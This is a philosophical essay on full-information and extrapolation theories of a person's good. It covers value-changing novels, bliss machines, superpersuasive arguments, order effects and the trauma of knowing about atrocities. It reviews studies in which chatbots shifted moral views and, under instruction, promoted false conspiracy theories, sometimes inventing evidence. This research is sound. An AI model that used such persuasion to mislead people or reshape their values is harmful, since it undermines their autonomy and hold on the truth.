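Allan Gibbard's counterexamples in *Wise Choices, Apt Feelings* (1990) involve desires that seem healthy. An honest civil servant has opportunities to take bribes but does not want to. If he dwelt vividly on everything the money could buy, he might start wanting to. Another man enjoys dining with friends, but he might lose that desire if he kept vividly in mind how the digestive system works. Neither man would believe anything false. Yet by Brandt's definition, the civil servant's wish to stay honest and the other man's wish to dine with friends would both be irrational. It seems more sensible to say that the civil servant has good reason not to dwell on the money.

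Recent work on temptation helps explain what would happen to the civil servant. Natalie Gold uses Richard Holton's term "judgment shift" for cases in which a tempted person comes to rank an option higher, rather than just feeling drawn to it. The shift is temporary and predictable to the person, and it involves no new information. John Schwenkler imagines a devil who wants him to watch soccer on a morning when he has decided to work on a paper. The devil praises the pleasures of soccer and reminds him that the deadline is far away, that he can easily make up the time, and that many of the other authors will probably be late. Schwenkler notes that this kind of temptation exploits a process that is often rational, since people should reconsider their plans when, for example, there is a family emergency. The civil servant may be in a similar position. He always knew what money could buy, so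 if dwelling on it changes his mind, the change comes from the added attention rather than from anything he has learned.

J. David Velleman found a deeper problem with vividness in a 1988 article on Brandt's definition of "good". People can represent the same facts in many ways, some more moving than others. A smoker may be unmoved by a percentage but horrified by a photograph of a diseased lung, even if both convey the same danger. The civil servant could think of the bribe as a number in a bank account or as his children playing in the garden of a new house. If no way of representing the facts is uniquely correct, there may be no single answer to what he would want in light of them. Don Loeb, another critic of full-information theories, also doubted that informed desires have the authority these theories give them.

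Brandt's best reply is that cognitive psychotherapy requires repeated exposure to all the relevant facts, so a daydream about a new house does not count. The civil servant would also have to imagine, just as vividly and often, the people his corruption would hurt, the fear of getting caught, and years of lying to his colleagues. The diner's disgust would probably wear off with repetition, much as medical students get used to dissection. If the civil servant still wanted the money after all this, Brandt could ask his critics what mistake the man was making, since he would have neglected no relevant fact. It also would not follow that he may take the bribe. Brandt defined moral rightness separately, in terms of the moral code that fully rational people would support for their society, and they would presumably support one that forbids bribery.

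This reply works for the diner, but the problem recurs with the civil servant, because someone has to decide how long he should spend imagining the new house and how long imagining the victims, and Velleman's point applies to every one of those images. Sennett adds that vividness, repetition and good timing are not themselves facts or logic, and that we don't seem to need them to grasp the facts properly when forming beliefs. Brandt kept these aids and excluded relaxation, although some of the therapies he drew on combine facts with relaxation or hypnosis and may not work with facts alone. Piper likewise finds assumptions about value in what Brandt called "value-free" reflection, which favors analysis and self-scrutiny over intuition and spontaneity. But she thinks these assumptions are unobjectionable, because rational dialogue would be impossible without them.

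Sennett's most far-reaching objection is that drugs, conditioning and psychoanalysis change desires, just as facts do. Evidence is the proper influence on beliefs and a drug is not, because a drug changes beliefs only by disrupting the process that normally forms them. But Sennett sees no ready argument that vivid exposure to facts doesn't disrupt the formation of desires in the same way.

### A novel that turns altruists into egoists

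Most of the changes that Brandt's critics describe look like lapses, but the philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes one that doesn't. A woman who thinks of herself as an altruist learns that a certain novel regularly turns its readers into egoists and would do the same to her. The novel contains no falsehoods or direct logical errors, and she doesn't usually avoid books. Before reading it, she could reasonably see it as brainwashing, but afterward she would see it as showing her a more compelling way to live. Carlsmith asks which view is true, and he doubts that we can answer this with a theory on which her idealized wants determine what is valuable for her.

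Suppose instead that the novel has a probability p of converting her. She is about to decide whether to give away a sum of money or keep it. By her present values, giving is worth 10 and keeping is worth 2. The novel also contains facts about charities that would let her do more good with the money, raising the value of giving to 14. But if it converts her, she will keep the money. The last column assumes that an egoist's values are the reverse of hers and that the facts about charities do not interest him.

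| | Chance | What she does | Value to an altruist | Value to an egoist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does not read | 1 | Gives | 10 | 2 |
| Reads and stays an altruist | 1 − p | Gives more effectively | 14 | 2 |
| Reads and converts | p | Keeps the money | 2 | 10 |

By her present values, reading is worth 14(1 − p) + 2p, or 14 − 12p, where p is the chance of conversion. This is more than the 10 she gets from not reading only if p is below 1/3. If p is one half, reading is worth 8 and she should not read the book. If conversion is certain, as in Carlsmith's version, reading is worth only 2.

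After she converts, she uses the last column. If she had not read the novel, she would have given the money away, which she now values at 2. Instead she has kept it, which she values at 10. She therefore approves of having read the novel, and would approve however high p had been. She made no mistake in either calculation, and she need not have changed her mind about any fact. We cannot use Good's theorem to decide whether to trust her verdict from before or after the conversion, because the theorem applies only when there is one set of utilities.

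The reasoning behind her refusal to read would protect an egoist as well as an altruist. Suppose a man values keeping his money at 10 and giving it away at 2. He can read a novel that contains excellent investment advice, which would raise the value of keeping the money to 14, but there is a chance p that the novel will turn him into an altruist. He too should read only if p is below 1/3. Many people would say that conversion would improve him and corrupt her. They may be right, but they would need a reason other than these numbers.

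Before she opens the book, the woman could instruct a friend to read it and give her money to whichever charity looks best in light of the facts. She would then get the full 14 with no risk of conversion. Ahmed and Salow's remedy works because she already knows that she wants the money to do good. It doesn't settle whether she should keep wanting that, which an ambitious extrapolation is supposed to determine.

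### A machine that wins over its users

Carlsmith credits a second case to Carl Shulman, in which people regularly come to see bliss as the highest good after spending time in a machine that induces it. This happens because the machine sends such strong reward signals to their brains. The signals are the same kind that travel, good food and romantic love produce. A woman who now cares more about other things than about pleasure learns that the machine would change her mind too. Would it make her addicted, or show her how good these experiences really are?

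The case for consulting the users is quite strong. Someone who has never felt such bliss lacks the accurate forecast that Sobel asks for. John Stuart Mill proposed comparing two pleasures by asking people who have experienced both, a test that Sobel sees as an inspiration for modern full-information theories. The users have experienced both the machine and ordinary life, and they choose the machine.

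However, a session in the machine both shows the user how the bliss feels and strengthens her desire to feel it again. Only the first effect gives her information. We could try to separate the two effects by waiting. A woman who left the machine a year ago might remember exactly how it felt but no longer crave it, and her preferences would then be better evidence of what the information does by itself. But her memory of the bliss might fade along with the craving, in which case she would no longer be fully informed. We also can't easily dismiss a preference just because rewards have strengthened it. Thousands of rewarding moments strengthen a parent's love for a child, and nobody proposes to correct for that.

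Piper describes two ways of reading Mill's test. On the "democratic" reading, a pleasure is higher because informed people choose it. On the "elite" reading, they choose it because their education and experience let them recognize that it is higher. Brandt's test can be read in the same two ways. A desire might be rational simply because it survives exposure to the facts, or it might survive because the person recognizes that it is rational. If the democratic reading is correct and the users' preference for the machine survives, the preference is rational however they acquired it. If the elite reading is correct, we can ask whether the users have recognized something valuable or are just hooked. But asking this requires treating the machine's value as separate from their preference for it, which means giving up the view that things are good because the idealized self wants them. Piper takes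 Brandt to have chosen the democratic reading and thinks the choice had "unfortunate implications".

### Pills, vampires and later selves

A pill that changes values seems easier to judge than a novel or a machine. Arbital argues that a pill that made people approve of murder would not make murder right, just as a pill that changed how many apples you think are on the table would not change the number of apples. Someone who took the murder pill would simply want to do something other than what is right.

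The comparison works for the pill because the pill gives no information, but it is less helpful with the novel. The altruist should ignore the egoist she would become if reading the novel is like taking the pill, but listen to her if it is more like counting the apples again with better eyesight. On Arbital's theory, we can't say which comparison is right until we know whether the extrapolation of her present mind includes reading the novel.

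Ordinary experiences, and not only brainwashing or pills, can change what a person wants. L. A. Paul's *Transformative Experience* (2014) discusses experiences that teach a person something she could not have learned otherwise and also change her deepest preferences. Paul's main real example is having a first child. In her best-known imaginary example, you have a chance to become a vampire. All your friends who have already done it love their new lives and urge you to join them, but you cannot know what it is like to be a vampire until you are one, and their enthusiasm may just be a result of the change. Paul argues that people cannot make such choices in the usual way, by imagining what each outcome would be like for them and comparing the values. She suggests that they might instead choose based on whether they want to discover who they would become.

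Full information would remove one of Paul's two difficulties, since an idealized self would know what every available life is like. But it might make the other worse. If someone can learn what it is like to be a vampire only by becoming one, the idealized self may have to undergo the same change in preferences that made the vampires hard to trust.

Pettigrew, in his work on choices that change the chooser, proposes instead that a person should choose by a weighted average of the utilities of her past, present and future selves. We can apply a simplified version, with one present self and one later self, to an altruist who is certain to convert if she reads the novel. Let w be the weight of her present self. Reading is worth 2w + 10(1 − w), or 10 − 8w. If she does not read, both selves are altruists who value giving at 10, so reading is worse unless her present self has no weight. But if the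 egoist would enjoy the money more than the altruist enjoys giving, and values keeping it at 14, then reading is worth 14 − 12w and is the better choice when w is below 1/3.

This calculation requires a common scale for the utilities of two very different people and a value for w. Someone who trusts only her present values sets w at 1. A theorist who gives all authority to the idealized self in effect sets it at 0. Such theorists would reject this description, because they mean to consult a better judge, not to side with one self against another. But they would then need to explain why the converted altruist is a better judge than she was before.

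### Discovery or conversion?

The converted person's own approval cannot make a change a discovery, because the egoist, the vampires and the murderer would all approve of what had happened to them. Elizabeth Harman argues that reasoning from "I'll be glad I did it" can fail even when the prediction is true. The earlier self's disapproval is no better as a test. A man whose parents taught him to despise his neighbors might refuse to read their memoirs because he knows he would end up liking them, but his refusal would not make liking them a corruption.

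One could also ask whether the facts require the change. Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, imagines a fully informed self who has a religious conversion that the information permits but does not rationally require. This self then thinks it desirable for the actual self to convert too. Shemmer argues that it would be unreasonable for the actual self to do so, even after learning that the informed self would like him to. The case of the egoist novel looks similar, provided that someone else could know all the same facts and remain an altruist. By contrast, if the woman who dislikes dogs does so because she expects them to bite, the facts do require her to think again.

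This test separates the dog case from the novel, but it may be too strict. On a Humean view, facts never require anyone to want something for its own sake. They don't require David to love music, or Sobel's taster to love butter pecan ice cream. A Humean who counted a change as a discovery only when the facts required it would have to reject every new intrinsic desire. Extrapolation could then do little more than correct people's choice of means.

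We could relax the test and ask whether the change grows out of something the person already cares about. The ice cream would pass, since the taster was already disposed to enjoy it, but the novel might pass too. The altruist already places some value on keeping her money, and the novelist could say that the book merely shows her how much she has always cared about herself. Most people have conflicting desires, so a writer who strengthens one of them can usually claim to have revealed what the reader really wanted.

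Velleman's objection suggests the more practical check of varying how the person learns the facts. If the altruist would become an egoist whether she read the novel, a dry summary of the same facts, or a retelling by an equally gifted writer who favored altruism, the facts themselves would seem to be responsible. If only the novel has this effect, the change is probably due more to the novelist's skill than to the facts. The civil servant's new interest in bribes might well fail this check, because it depends on how he pictures the money.

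But the check could mislead us, because a desire that appears only after a vivid account may still be a response to something real. Sidgwick and Sobel wanted vivid information because a dry summary can leave out what an experience is like. The check also helps little with the machine. Its users would probably come to prefer it whatever description they had heard beforehand, and we would still not know whether they had learned something about bliss or only become attached to it.

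## Can an argument convince people whether or not it is sound?

The users of the bliss machine changed their minds because of an experience. Arguments can change minds too, and an extrapolation would supply a great many arguments. In Arbital's version of the theory, the three main ways of improving on the actual self are more knowledge, more self-understanding and considering more arguments. One example is a man who wants revenge on the Capulet family but would give up the idea after a long talk about what revenge does to civilizations. A gifted speaker might also talk a peaceful man into a feud, and an idealized self that hears every argument would hear both talks.

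A superpersuasive argument would convince a person whether or not it was sound. Its conclusion may be true, but the person would also have accepted it if it were false. Even if such arguments are very rare, an exhaustive search will find them. Suppose one in a million unsound arguments would fool a certain woman. If she hears a thousand unsound arguments in her life, there is about a 0.1 percent chance that any of them will fool her. If her idealized self hears a trillion, about a million will fool it.

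A defender of extrapolation could reply that the idealized self would also hear the best rebuttal to each of these arguments. The rebuttals would help only if the idealized self were still willing to listen. An argument that convinced it that all critics are dishonest would weaken every later rebuttal.

Arbital's condition that the arguments must not be "hacking my brain" is meant to address this problem. It would exclude, for example, rotating spiral patterns that exploit some quirk of the brain, but applying it to arguments requires a test. The test can't be whether an argument would persuade every competent reasoner, because Arbital holds that no moral argument would, so it has to work for one particular kind of mind. An AI that cared only about making paperclips could follow each step of an argument against killing people and go on making paperclips, without having made any mistake.

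### Would it have worked for any conclusion?

Carlsmith, who credits a discussion with Shulman, considers the idea that a method of persuasion is suspect if it would have worked whatever the content. If Bob is such a fiery orator that he could convince you of anything, you should worry about whatever he has convinced you of.

For factual claims, probability theory implies that being convinced by an argument is evidence for the claim only if the argument is more likely to convince people when the claim is true. Suppose you give Bob's claim a probability of 0.2, so the odds are 1 to 4. His speeches convince 90 percent of listeners when his claim is true and 30 percent when it is false. If you find his speech convincing, you should triple the odds to 3 to 4, a probability of about 0.43. If he convinces 90 percent of listeners either way, the odds should stay at 1 to 4, however sure you feel.

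The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander describes in *Epistemic Learned Helplessness* (2013) how he read Immanuel Velikovsky, who rewrote ancient history around cosmic catastrophes, and found him convincing. He then found the rebuttals convincing too. Reading other cranks settled the matter, because they argued just as well for theories that could not all be true. Alexander concluded that in a field he did not know well, his inability to refute an argument was very weak evidence that it was right, and that he should keep the view he started with. He suspects that most people's reluctance to follow a clever argument to its conclusion protects them.

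An amateur does well to ignore arguments about ancient history that he cannot refute, because he can defer to historians. But a man who did the same with moral arguments in 1750, when most people around him accepted slavery, might have dismissed a sound argument for abolition. The idealized self also has no experts to defer to about its own values, and there would be little point in letting it hear arguments if it ignored every one it could not refute.

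Carlsmith finds that the test rejects too much. People grow attached to their home town and family, and they would have grown attached to different ones if they had grown up elsewhere. This perhaps seems harmless because people who love different towns need not disagree about anything, but upbringing also gives people conflicting views about honor or obedience, and we don't usually call that brainwashing.

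Experiments with chatbots raise the same difficulty. In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) built two chatbots from the same model, OpenAI's GPT-4o. One argued from deontological principles, under which some acts are wrong even when they do more good than harm, and the other from utilitarian principles, under which the right act is whatever produces the most well-being. The researchers randomly assigned 124 people to discuss 20 moral dilemmas with one of the chatbots. Each group moved toward the view it had heard. Right after the conversations, the groups differed by 0.90 standard deviations in deontological inclination and 0.98 in utilitarian inclination. Two weeks later, the differences were 0.53 and 0.73.

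Both chatbots look suspect on Shulman's test, since the same software moved people in either direction. But a good ethics teacher could probably do the same with two classes of students, because there are good arguments for both theories. The researchers also measured the two inclinations separately and found that each chatbot strengthened one without weakening the other, as we would expect if people had taken in new considerations and kept their old ones.

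In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), a chatbot shifted the same people's moral judgments in both directions. The 53 participants rated how immoral various acts were on a nine-point scale, and the chatbot then argued for a stricter view of the acts they had rated low and a more lenient view of those they had rated high. The low ratings rose from 3.19 to 4.44 on average, the high ones fell from 7.49 to 7.10, and both changes lasted at least two weeks. Some of this might have happened without the chatbot, because it always pushed toward the middle of the scale, and people who give an extreme answer once tend to give a milder one next time. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled this out, but with so few participants the study needs repeating.

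Shulman's test also accepts too much. Some dangerous messages may work only because of their particular content, so nobody could use the same method to promote anything else. The novel that turns altruists into egoists may be one of them. The calculation about Bob also relied on his claim being true or false regardless of whether anyone believed it. If what is good for a person is whatever her idealized self ends up wanting, no such independent fact exists, so her conviction can't be evidence of one.

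### Does it lead people toward the truth?

We could instead call a method legitimate if it convinces people of true claims more often than false ones. Researchers can measure this for factual claims. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then discussed it with a chatbot instructed to argue for or against it. The researchers checked the theories and found that 91 percent were false.

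Costello had already shown in 2024 that such conversations can reduce belief in conspiracy theories. In the new experiments, a version of GPT-4o without safeguards lowered belief by 12.1 points on a 100-point scale when it argued against the theory, but raised it by 13.6 points when it argued in favor. The standard version had similar effects. On average, then, arguing for the truth was no more persuasive than arguing against it. But 16 percent of people moved by 40 points or more when the chatbot argued against their theory, compared with 7 percent when it argued in favor.

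The researchers then told the model to use only accurate claims. It still lowered belief by 11.0 points but now raised it by only 4.6, partly because it sometimes argued against the theory it was supposed to defend. When it did defend the theory, it kept about 64 percent of its usual effect, apparently by choosing true facts that suggested a false conclusion. A filter, meaning a rule that decides which facts, arguments or experiences reach the idealized self, would therefore let some misleading arguments through if it only checked whether each statement was true.

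Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, found signs of a trade-off between persuasiveness and accuracy. They had 76,977 British adults talk with one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. The models were most persuasive when they were instructed to fill the conversation with facts and evidence, which shifted opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when they were simply told to be as persuasive as possible. But when one recent version of GPT-4o was instructed to use facts and evidence, the share of its claims that were accurate fell from 78 to 62 percent.

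The false claims may not have been what persuaded people. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it produced more falsehoods but was no more persuasive. Across all the conditions, the total number of claims predicted persuasion, and counting the inaccurate ones separately did not improve the prediction. A model that has to produce a lot of evidence quickly may simply get more of it wrong.

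Another part of the same project is closer to what an extrapolation might do. At each turn, one model wrote at least 12 possible replies, and the software sent the one that a second model predicted would be most persuasive. With open-source models, this increased persuasion by 2.3 points and reduced the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points. Both effects are small, but each reply was chosen from a small set. An extrapolation that presented every possible argument to the idealized self and kept whatever changed its mind would also be selecting arguments for persuasiveness, from a vastly larger set.

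People can learn to ignore a bad adviser if they find out when it was wrong. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) asked people questions about science, logic and probability, then had them discuss five of the questions with a chatbot. When participants learned the right answer after each conversation, they came to trust the chatbot 67 percent of the time if it was always right, but only 21 percent of the time if it was always wrong. Without this feedback, the always-wrong chatbot persuaded them 48 percent of the time and the always-right one 38 percent, which the researchers treat as no real difference.

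Nobody can give the idealized self the correct answers to questions about what to want, and if its wants determine what is good for a person, there are no correct answers apart from those wants. But many moral arguments depend on factual claims, such as claims about what revenge does to civilizations, and the test can still be useful for those.

Carlsmith discusses a way to extend it, which he credits to Nick Beckstead. We would find out which standards of reasoning work in subjects like physics and mathematics, then apply them to values. This would give us a reason to distrust flattery and exhaustion, since they mislead people about facts. But it would leave many questions unanswered. For example, if scientists prefer simple theories because the truth about nature is often simple, that is no reason to prefer simple values.

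### Would the person approve of the method?

Arbital suggests using whatever conditions the person would endorse. This handles the easy cases well. Hardly anyone wants a spiral pattern to determine their values, and most people are happy to have come to love a place by living in it.

It is harder to say which version of the person we should ask. Carlsmith notes that the actual self may be as torn about how to reflect as about what to want. She may also approve of a bad method: some people would happily look at the whirling pixels, and others would choose a way of reflecting that settled their beliefs early and kept them ignorant. Asking the final self is no better, because the convert to egoism would approve of the novel too.

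People may also misjudge attempts to persuade them. Teng and colleagues' participants found the persuasive chatbot no more convincing than a neutral one that avoided moral discussion, even though only the persuasive one changed their ratings. In the first of the conspiracy experiments, Costello and colleagues found that people rated the chatbot's arguments as stronger, and the chatbot as more collaborative, when it defended a conspiracy theory. This may be because it was agreeing with something they already half believed.

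One improvement is to ask whether the person would approve of an accurate description of the method. Jones and colleagues found that flattery was the tactic most closely associated with successful persuasion, but few people would accept "we flattered you until you agreed" as a good way to form a belief. This version of the test excludes flattery, threats and wearing people down. It might not exclude the egoist novel, though. An accurate description might say that the book portrays a selfish life vividly and sympathetically, and many people would say they are glad to have been changed by books that portray a life in that way.

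### Does it matter which argument comes first?

Even if a test admitted only good arguments, the idealized self's final values might still depend on the order in which it heard them, a problem known as path dependence. A commenter called Marcello raised this objection to Yudkowsky's writings on ethics in 2008. Your mood when you first heard an argument could influence whether you came to trust it, and the arguments you trusted would affect how you received later ones. Two runs of the same extrapolation could therefore produce very different values, even if neither contained a bad argument.

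There is good evidence that the order of hypothetical cases affects even professional philosophers' moral judgments. In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012) found that order influenced philosophers' judgments about as much as other people's, and that it also influenced which general principles the philosophers endorsed afterward.

Three years later, Schwitzgebel and Cushman looked for conditions that would remove the effect. For *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, they recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Many of them rated two ways of saving five people from a runaway boxcar. In Switch, someone diverts the boxcar onto a side track, where it kills one person. In Push, someone shoves a hiker with a heavy backpack into its path. When Switch came first,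 24 percent of participants gave the two acts the same moral rating, compared with 45 percent when Push came first.

The order of the cases influenced philosophers about as much as everyone else. The researchers told half the participants to think about arguments on both sides and about other versions of each case, and made them wait at least 15 seconds before answering. These participants took about twice as long, but order influenced them just as much. Neither familiarity with the problem nor a stable prior opinion about it reduced the effect. Among philosophy professors who specialized in ethics, the share who gave equal ratings rose from 26 percent to 56 percent when Switch came second. The change was smaller among other philosophers, though that difference could be due to chance.

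Wording also affected the participants' choices. They chose between a program that would save some disaster victims for certain and a gamble that might save all of them or none. Among philosophers, 79 percent chose the gamble when the options were described in terms of deaths, but only 32 percent did when equivalent options were described in terms of lives saved.

People made all of these judgments in a minute or two, whereas an idealized self could reflect for years. Order also had less effect on the philosophers' principles in the later study. In the earlier one, it affected whether they endorsed the doctrine of double effect, which holds that it is worse to harm someone as a means to an end than as a side effect. In the later one, it made no real difference, with 59 percent endorsing the doctrine after seeing Switch first and 62 percent after seeing it second. Schwitzgebel and Cushman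 say they were surprised by their main result, and that they would not expect a philosopher who had written classic papers on these cases to waver in this way. So the experiments show that expertise and a little reflection don't remove order effects, but a great deal of reflection might.

Yudkowsky replied to Marcello that an AI should act where the extrapolation gives coherent results and hold back where it does not. We could run the extrapolation many times, vary the order of the arguments, and rely only on conclusions that appear in every run. This seems a good way to filter out the effects of mood and timing, but it would not catch a superpersuasive argument that succeeded in every run. Carlsmith imagines an idea that takes over every version of him on the way to full information, no matter what they do to avoid it. The runs would then agree, and unless some version that had not met the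 idea was supervising them, nothing would distinguish this from agreement produced by a good argument.

### How persuasive are people and machines so far?

Nobody has found an argument that convinces everyone, and the effects researchers have measured are much smaller. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had 900 people debate social and political topics online with another person or with GPT-4. When GPT-4 had some personal information about its opponents, the odds that they would move further toward its side were 81 percent higher than in debates between two people (confidence interval 26 to 161 percent). The effect is smaller than that sounds because, leaving out ties, GPT-4 was the more persuasive debater about 64 percent of the time.

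Without the personal information, GPT-4 did not clearly beat the human debaters. This seemed to show that its advantage came from tailoring arguments to the individual, which would be worrying for an extrapolation that has a complete model of someone's mind. But *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) reported a calculation error. Once corrected, the difference between GPT-4 with and without the personal information was not statistically significant. In the much larger British experiments of 2025, personalization added less than half a point on average.

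Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, paid them to prepare, and compared them with AI models. The debaters shifted opinions on British policy issues by 8.3 points more than a conversation about a neutral topic did, and the AI models shifted them by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. But when the researchers limited the AI to human message length and writing speed, it only tied with debaters who had practiced against it. The advantage seems to come from how much information the models can supply in a short time. Among people who began by opposing the policy, 48 percent supported it after talking with an unrestricted AI, compared with between 24 and 34 percent for the various groups of human persuaders.

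In the British experiments of 2025, Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, instructions and training would shift opinions by 15.9 points on average and by 26.5 points among people who had disagreed at the start. About 30 percent of the AI's claims would be inaccurate under that combination, compared with 16 percent in a typical condition. One month after conversations with GPT-4o, between 36 and 42 percent of the original effect remained. Larger models were only slightly more persuasive, by an estimated 1.6 points for each tenfold increase in training computation. *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion* (2025) also reported that, for single written messages, the gains from size shrink as models grow.

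The largest average increase in belief in the conspiracy experiments was 23 points, produced by Claude Opus 4.6, a newer model that had permission to invent evidence. (Another newer model, GPT-5.2, mostly refused to defend the theories, and belief in them fell.) These participants had all chosen theories they were already unsure about. Their new beliefs were also easy to undo. In the first experiment, a second conversation that corrected the false claims reduced belief by 19.2 points, leaving it 5.8 points lower than before the first conversation.

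An argument that could convince anyone of anything would have to persuade nearly everyone, including firm opponents who cared deeply about the subject, and they would have to stay persuaded after hearing a good rebuttal. None of these experiments comes close to showing such an effect. The studies of moral views changed how people rated hypothetical acts, but there is no sign that anyone gave up a commitment that had shaped their life.

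Still, most of the conversations lasted around ten minutes, and the persuaders knew very little about the people they talked to. An AI carrying out an extrapolation might have a detailed model of the person's brain and unlimited time to search for whatever would persuade them. We can't infer from these results what such a search would find.

Extrapolation could also go wrong without any single overwhelming argument. Suppose an idealized self hears 10,000 unsound arguments, and each moves its view by a tenth of a point on a 100-point scale. If the directions are random, its view will typically end up about 10 points from where it started, because random steps mostly cancel out. If even 55 percent push the same way, its view will drift about 100 points, the length of the scale.

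A better reasoner might be harder to persuade. Jones and colleagues found that people who enjoy thinking hard resisted persuasion best, and in the conspiracy experiments the more educated participants changed their minds slightly less. But the order of the cases influenced the philosophers who rated Switch and Push as much as it did anyone else, even though they had years of training in argument, many of them on that problem.

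## Can knowledge of horrors damage the judgment of the person who holds it?

The persuaders in these experiments set out to change people's minds, but information can also affect someone's judgment when nobody intends it to. An idealized self with full information would know about every massacre, every act of torture and every child who starved. Whether a human mind could know all this and still judge well depends partly on what kind of knowledge the theory requires.

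### Knowing that it happened and knowing what it was like

A woman can know that soldiers killed 300 people in a village without picturing any of it. Most educated adults know many facts like this and are not much disturbed by them. The woman could also learn about the massacre from film and survivors' testimony, until she had some idea of what the victims saw and felt.

Shemmer traces how full-information theories moved from requiring factual knowledge toward requiring vivid knowledge. The simplest version gives the idealized self the facts about its options. But someone can hear facts without taking them in, so theorists added the capacity to understand them. A person choosing between two movies also needs to know how each would affect her, which she can find out only by watching them. The resulting theory requires the idealized self to have experienced every life open to the actual self.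 Railton's idealized self, A+, must also be vividly informed.

A theorist does not have to go this far. Carlsmith (2021), in *On the limits of idealized values*, lists full information and vivid imaginative acquaintance as separate ways of idealizing a person. To show why someone might want both, he describes Denny, who is about to buy a $10,000 grand piano. Denny already knows that giving the money to a malaria charity instead would probably save several lives. If he vividly imagined what saving them meant, he would rather donate.

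A theory of one person's good, taken strictly, needs only the facts that bear on that person's choices. A woman deciding between teaching and law may not need to know about the massacre. But if she cares about strangers, as Denny does, what happens to them bears on what she should do with her life. CEV includes even more information, since in Arbital's version people know everything the AI knows.

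No human could hold all of these horrors vividly in mind. At one minute per victim and eight hours a day, a person would need more than five years to imagine a million deaths. Carlsmith thinks a being with full information would need something like a brain the size of a galaxy, and he doubts that he could understand what such a being wanted. Norlin (1995), reviewing an article by the philosopher Connie Rosati, suggests a more modest standard, on which a fully informed person knows everything she is capable of knowing. This standard limits how many horrors she would know about but not how severe they are, since anyone can take in a film of one murder. Norlin also reports that Rosati describes good conditions for judging as being free of emotional distress and aware of the available information. When the information is about atrocities, a person may be unable to meet both conditions.

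### People who see horrors through records

Content moderators, who decide what to remove from online platforms, watch recordings of violence and abuse as part of their job. They are probably the closest real example of an idealized self that learns about atrocities it did not witness. Under DSM-5, the standard American diagnostic manual, viewing images can count as a cause of post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) only when it is part of a person's job.

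*I've Seen Enough* (Gauthier, Ali and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 166 moderators who worked for international contractors and spent an average of three hours a day on potentially distressing material. Trained interviewers also assessed 19 moderators in the Seattle area and, for comparison, 26 data labelers and technical support workers there.

| Group | Method | Probable or diagnosed PTSD |
|---|---|---|
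| 166 international moderators | Questionnaire | 25.9% |
| The 90 of them with a qualifying trauma | Questionnaire | 47.8% |
| 19 Seattle moderators | Questionnaire | 26.3% |
| The same 19 | Interview | 5.3% (one person) |
| 26 Seattle comparison workers | Questionnaire | 15.4% |
| The same 26 | Interview | 0% |

The first two rows describe the same 43 people, divided by different totals. The drop from 26.3 to 5.3 percent matters more, because four of the five moderators who passed the questionnaire's threshold did not have PTSD according to a clinical interview. The interviewers rated the moderators' symptoms as much more severe than the comparison group's, but they rated symptoms only in people with a qualifying trauma. The comparison group's average of 0.04 is what we would get if one person scored 1 and the other 25 automatically scored 0. The two groups reported similar numbers of unwanted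 memories from work, although the moderators found their worst ones more distressing.

The people who answer such surveys may not be typical. Suppose one moderator in ten has PTSD, and those who have it are three times as likely to respond to a survey about mental health. Then a quarter of the responses will come from people with PTSD. A survey can also underestimate the harm. Gauthier and colleagues recruited only current moderators, and those the job harmed most may have quit.

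Different ways of recruiting moderators have produced different results. Spence and colleagues (2024), in *Content moderator mental health, secondary trauma and wellbeing*, found clinical levels of distress in 53 percent of the moderators who answered an open online survey. Spence and DeMarco (2025), in *Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles*, recruited 160 moderators through a single company, and just over a quarter had moderate to severe distress, according to Middlesex University, where Spence and DeMarco work. The two figures may use different thresholds. *Measuring the Mental Health of Content Reviewers, a Systematic Review* (2025) found only a few recent studies and little agreement about what to measure.

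Research on jurors has the same weakness. According to *Trauma in the courtroom*, up to half of jurors in mostly American studies had symptoms such as intrusive thoughts and trouble sleeping, which lasted for months in a minority. One British study that found distress relied on 64 jurors who had volunteered for it. The largest, with 1,175 jurors, found that most considered the experience positive. Spence and DeMarco point to a larger literature that also links exposure to other people's suffering with trauma symptoms in police officers and social workers, though people in these jobs meet victims as well as read about them.

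So records alone seem to give some people lasting symptoms, but most people who see them do not develop PTSD, and nobody has a reliable figure for the share who do. Gauthier and colleagues also found that, among the 90 international moderators with a qualifying trauma, those who used more mental imagery in everyday life had more severe PTSD symptoms. Hours of exposure and scores on an empathy questionnaire did not predict severity. This is only a correlation in a small sample, but it matters for extrapolation because many theorists want the idealized self to have a vivid imagination.

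### Does exposure change what people believe and condemn?

A person can have nightmares and still judge well, but the philosopher Helga Varden argues in *A Kantian Account of Trauma* that trauma often distorts judgment. When something triggers it, she writes, victims, wrongdoers and bystanders easily become numb, destructive or moralizing as they try to defend themselves, and often deceive themselves about what they are doing. Her argument is philosophical, but a few experiments have tested whether repeated exposure changes people's judgments.

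Journalists had reported that some content moderators came to believe the conspiracy theories they were supposed to remove, and that a few had begun to doubt parts of the history of the Holocaust. In *Accuracy prompts protect professional content moderators from the illusory truth effect*, Lin, Savio and colleagues (2024) tested a possible cause, the illusory truth effect, in which people find a claim more believable because they have seen it before. In the study, 199 moderators, most of them in India and the Philippines, rated how interesting 16 headlines about COVID-19 were, and later judged the accuracy of those headlines and 32 new ones. They rated 48.5 percent of the repeated headlines as true, compared with 45.3 percent of the new ones, and the effect was about as large for false headlines as for true ones.

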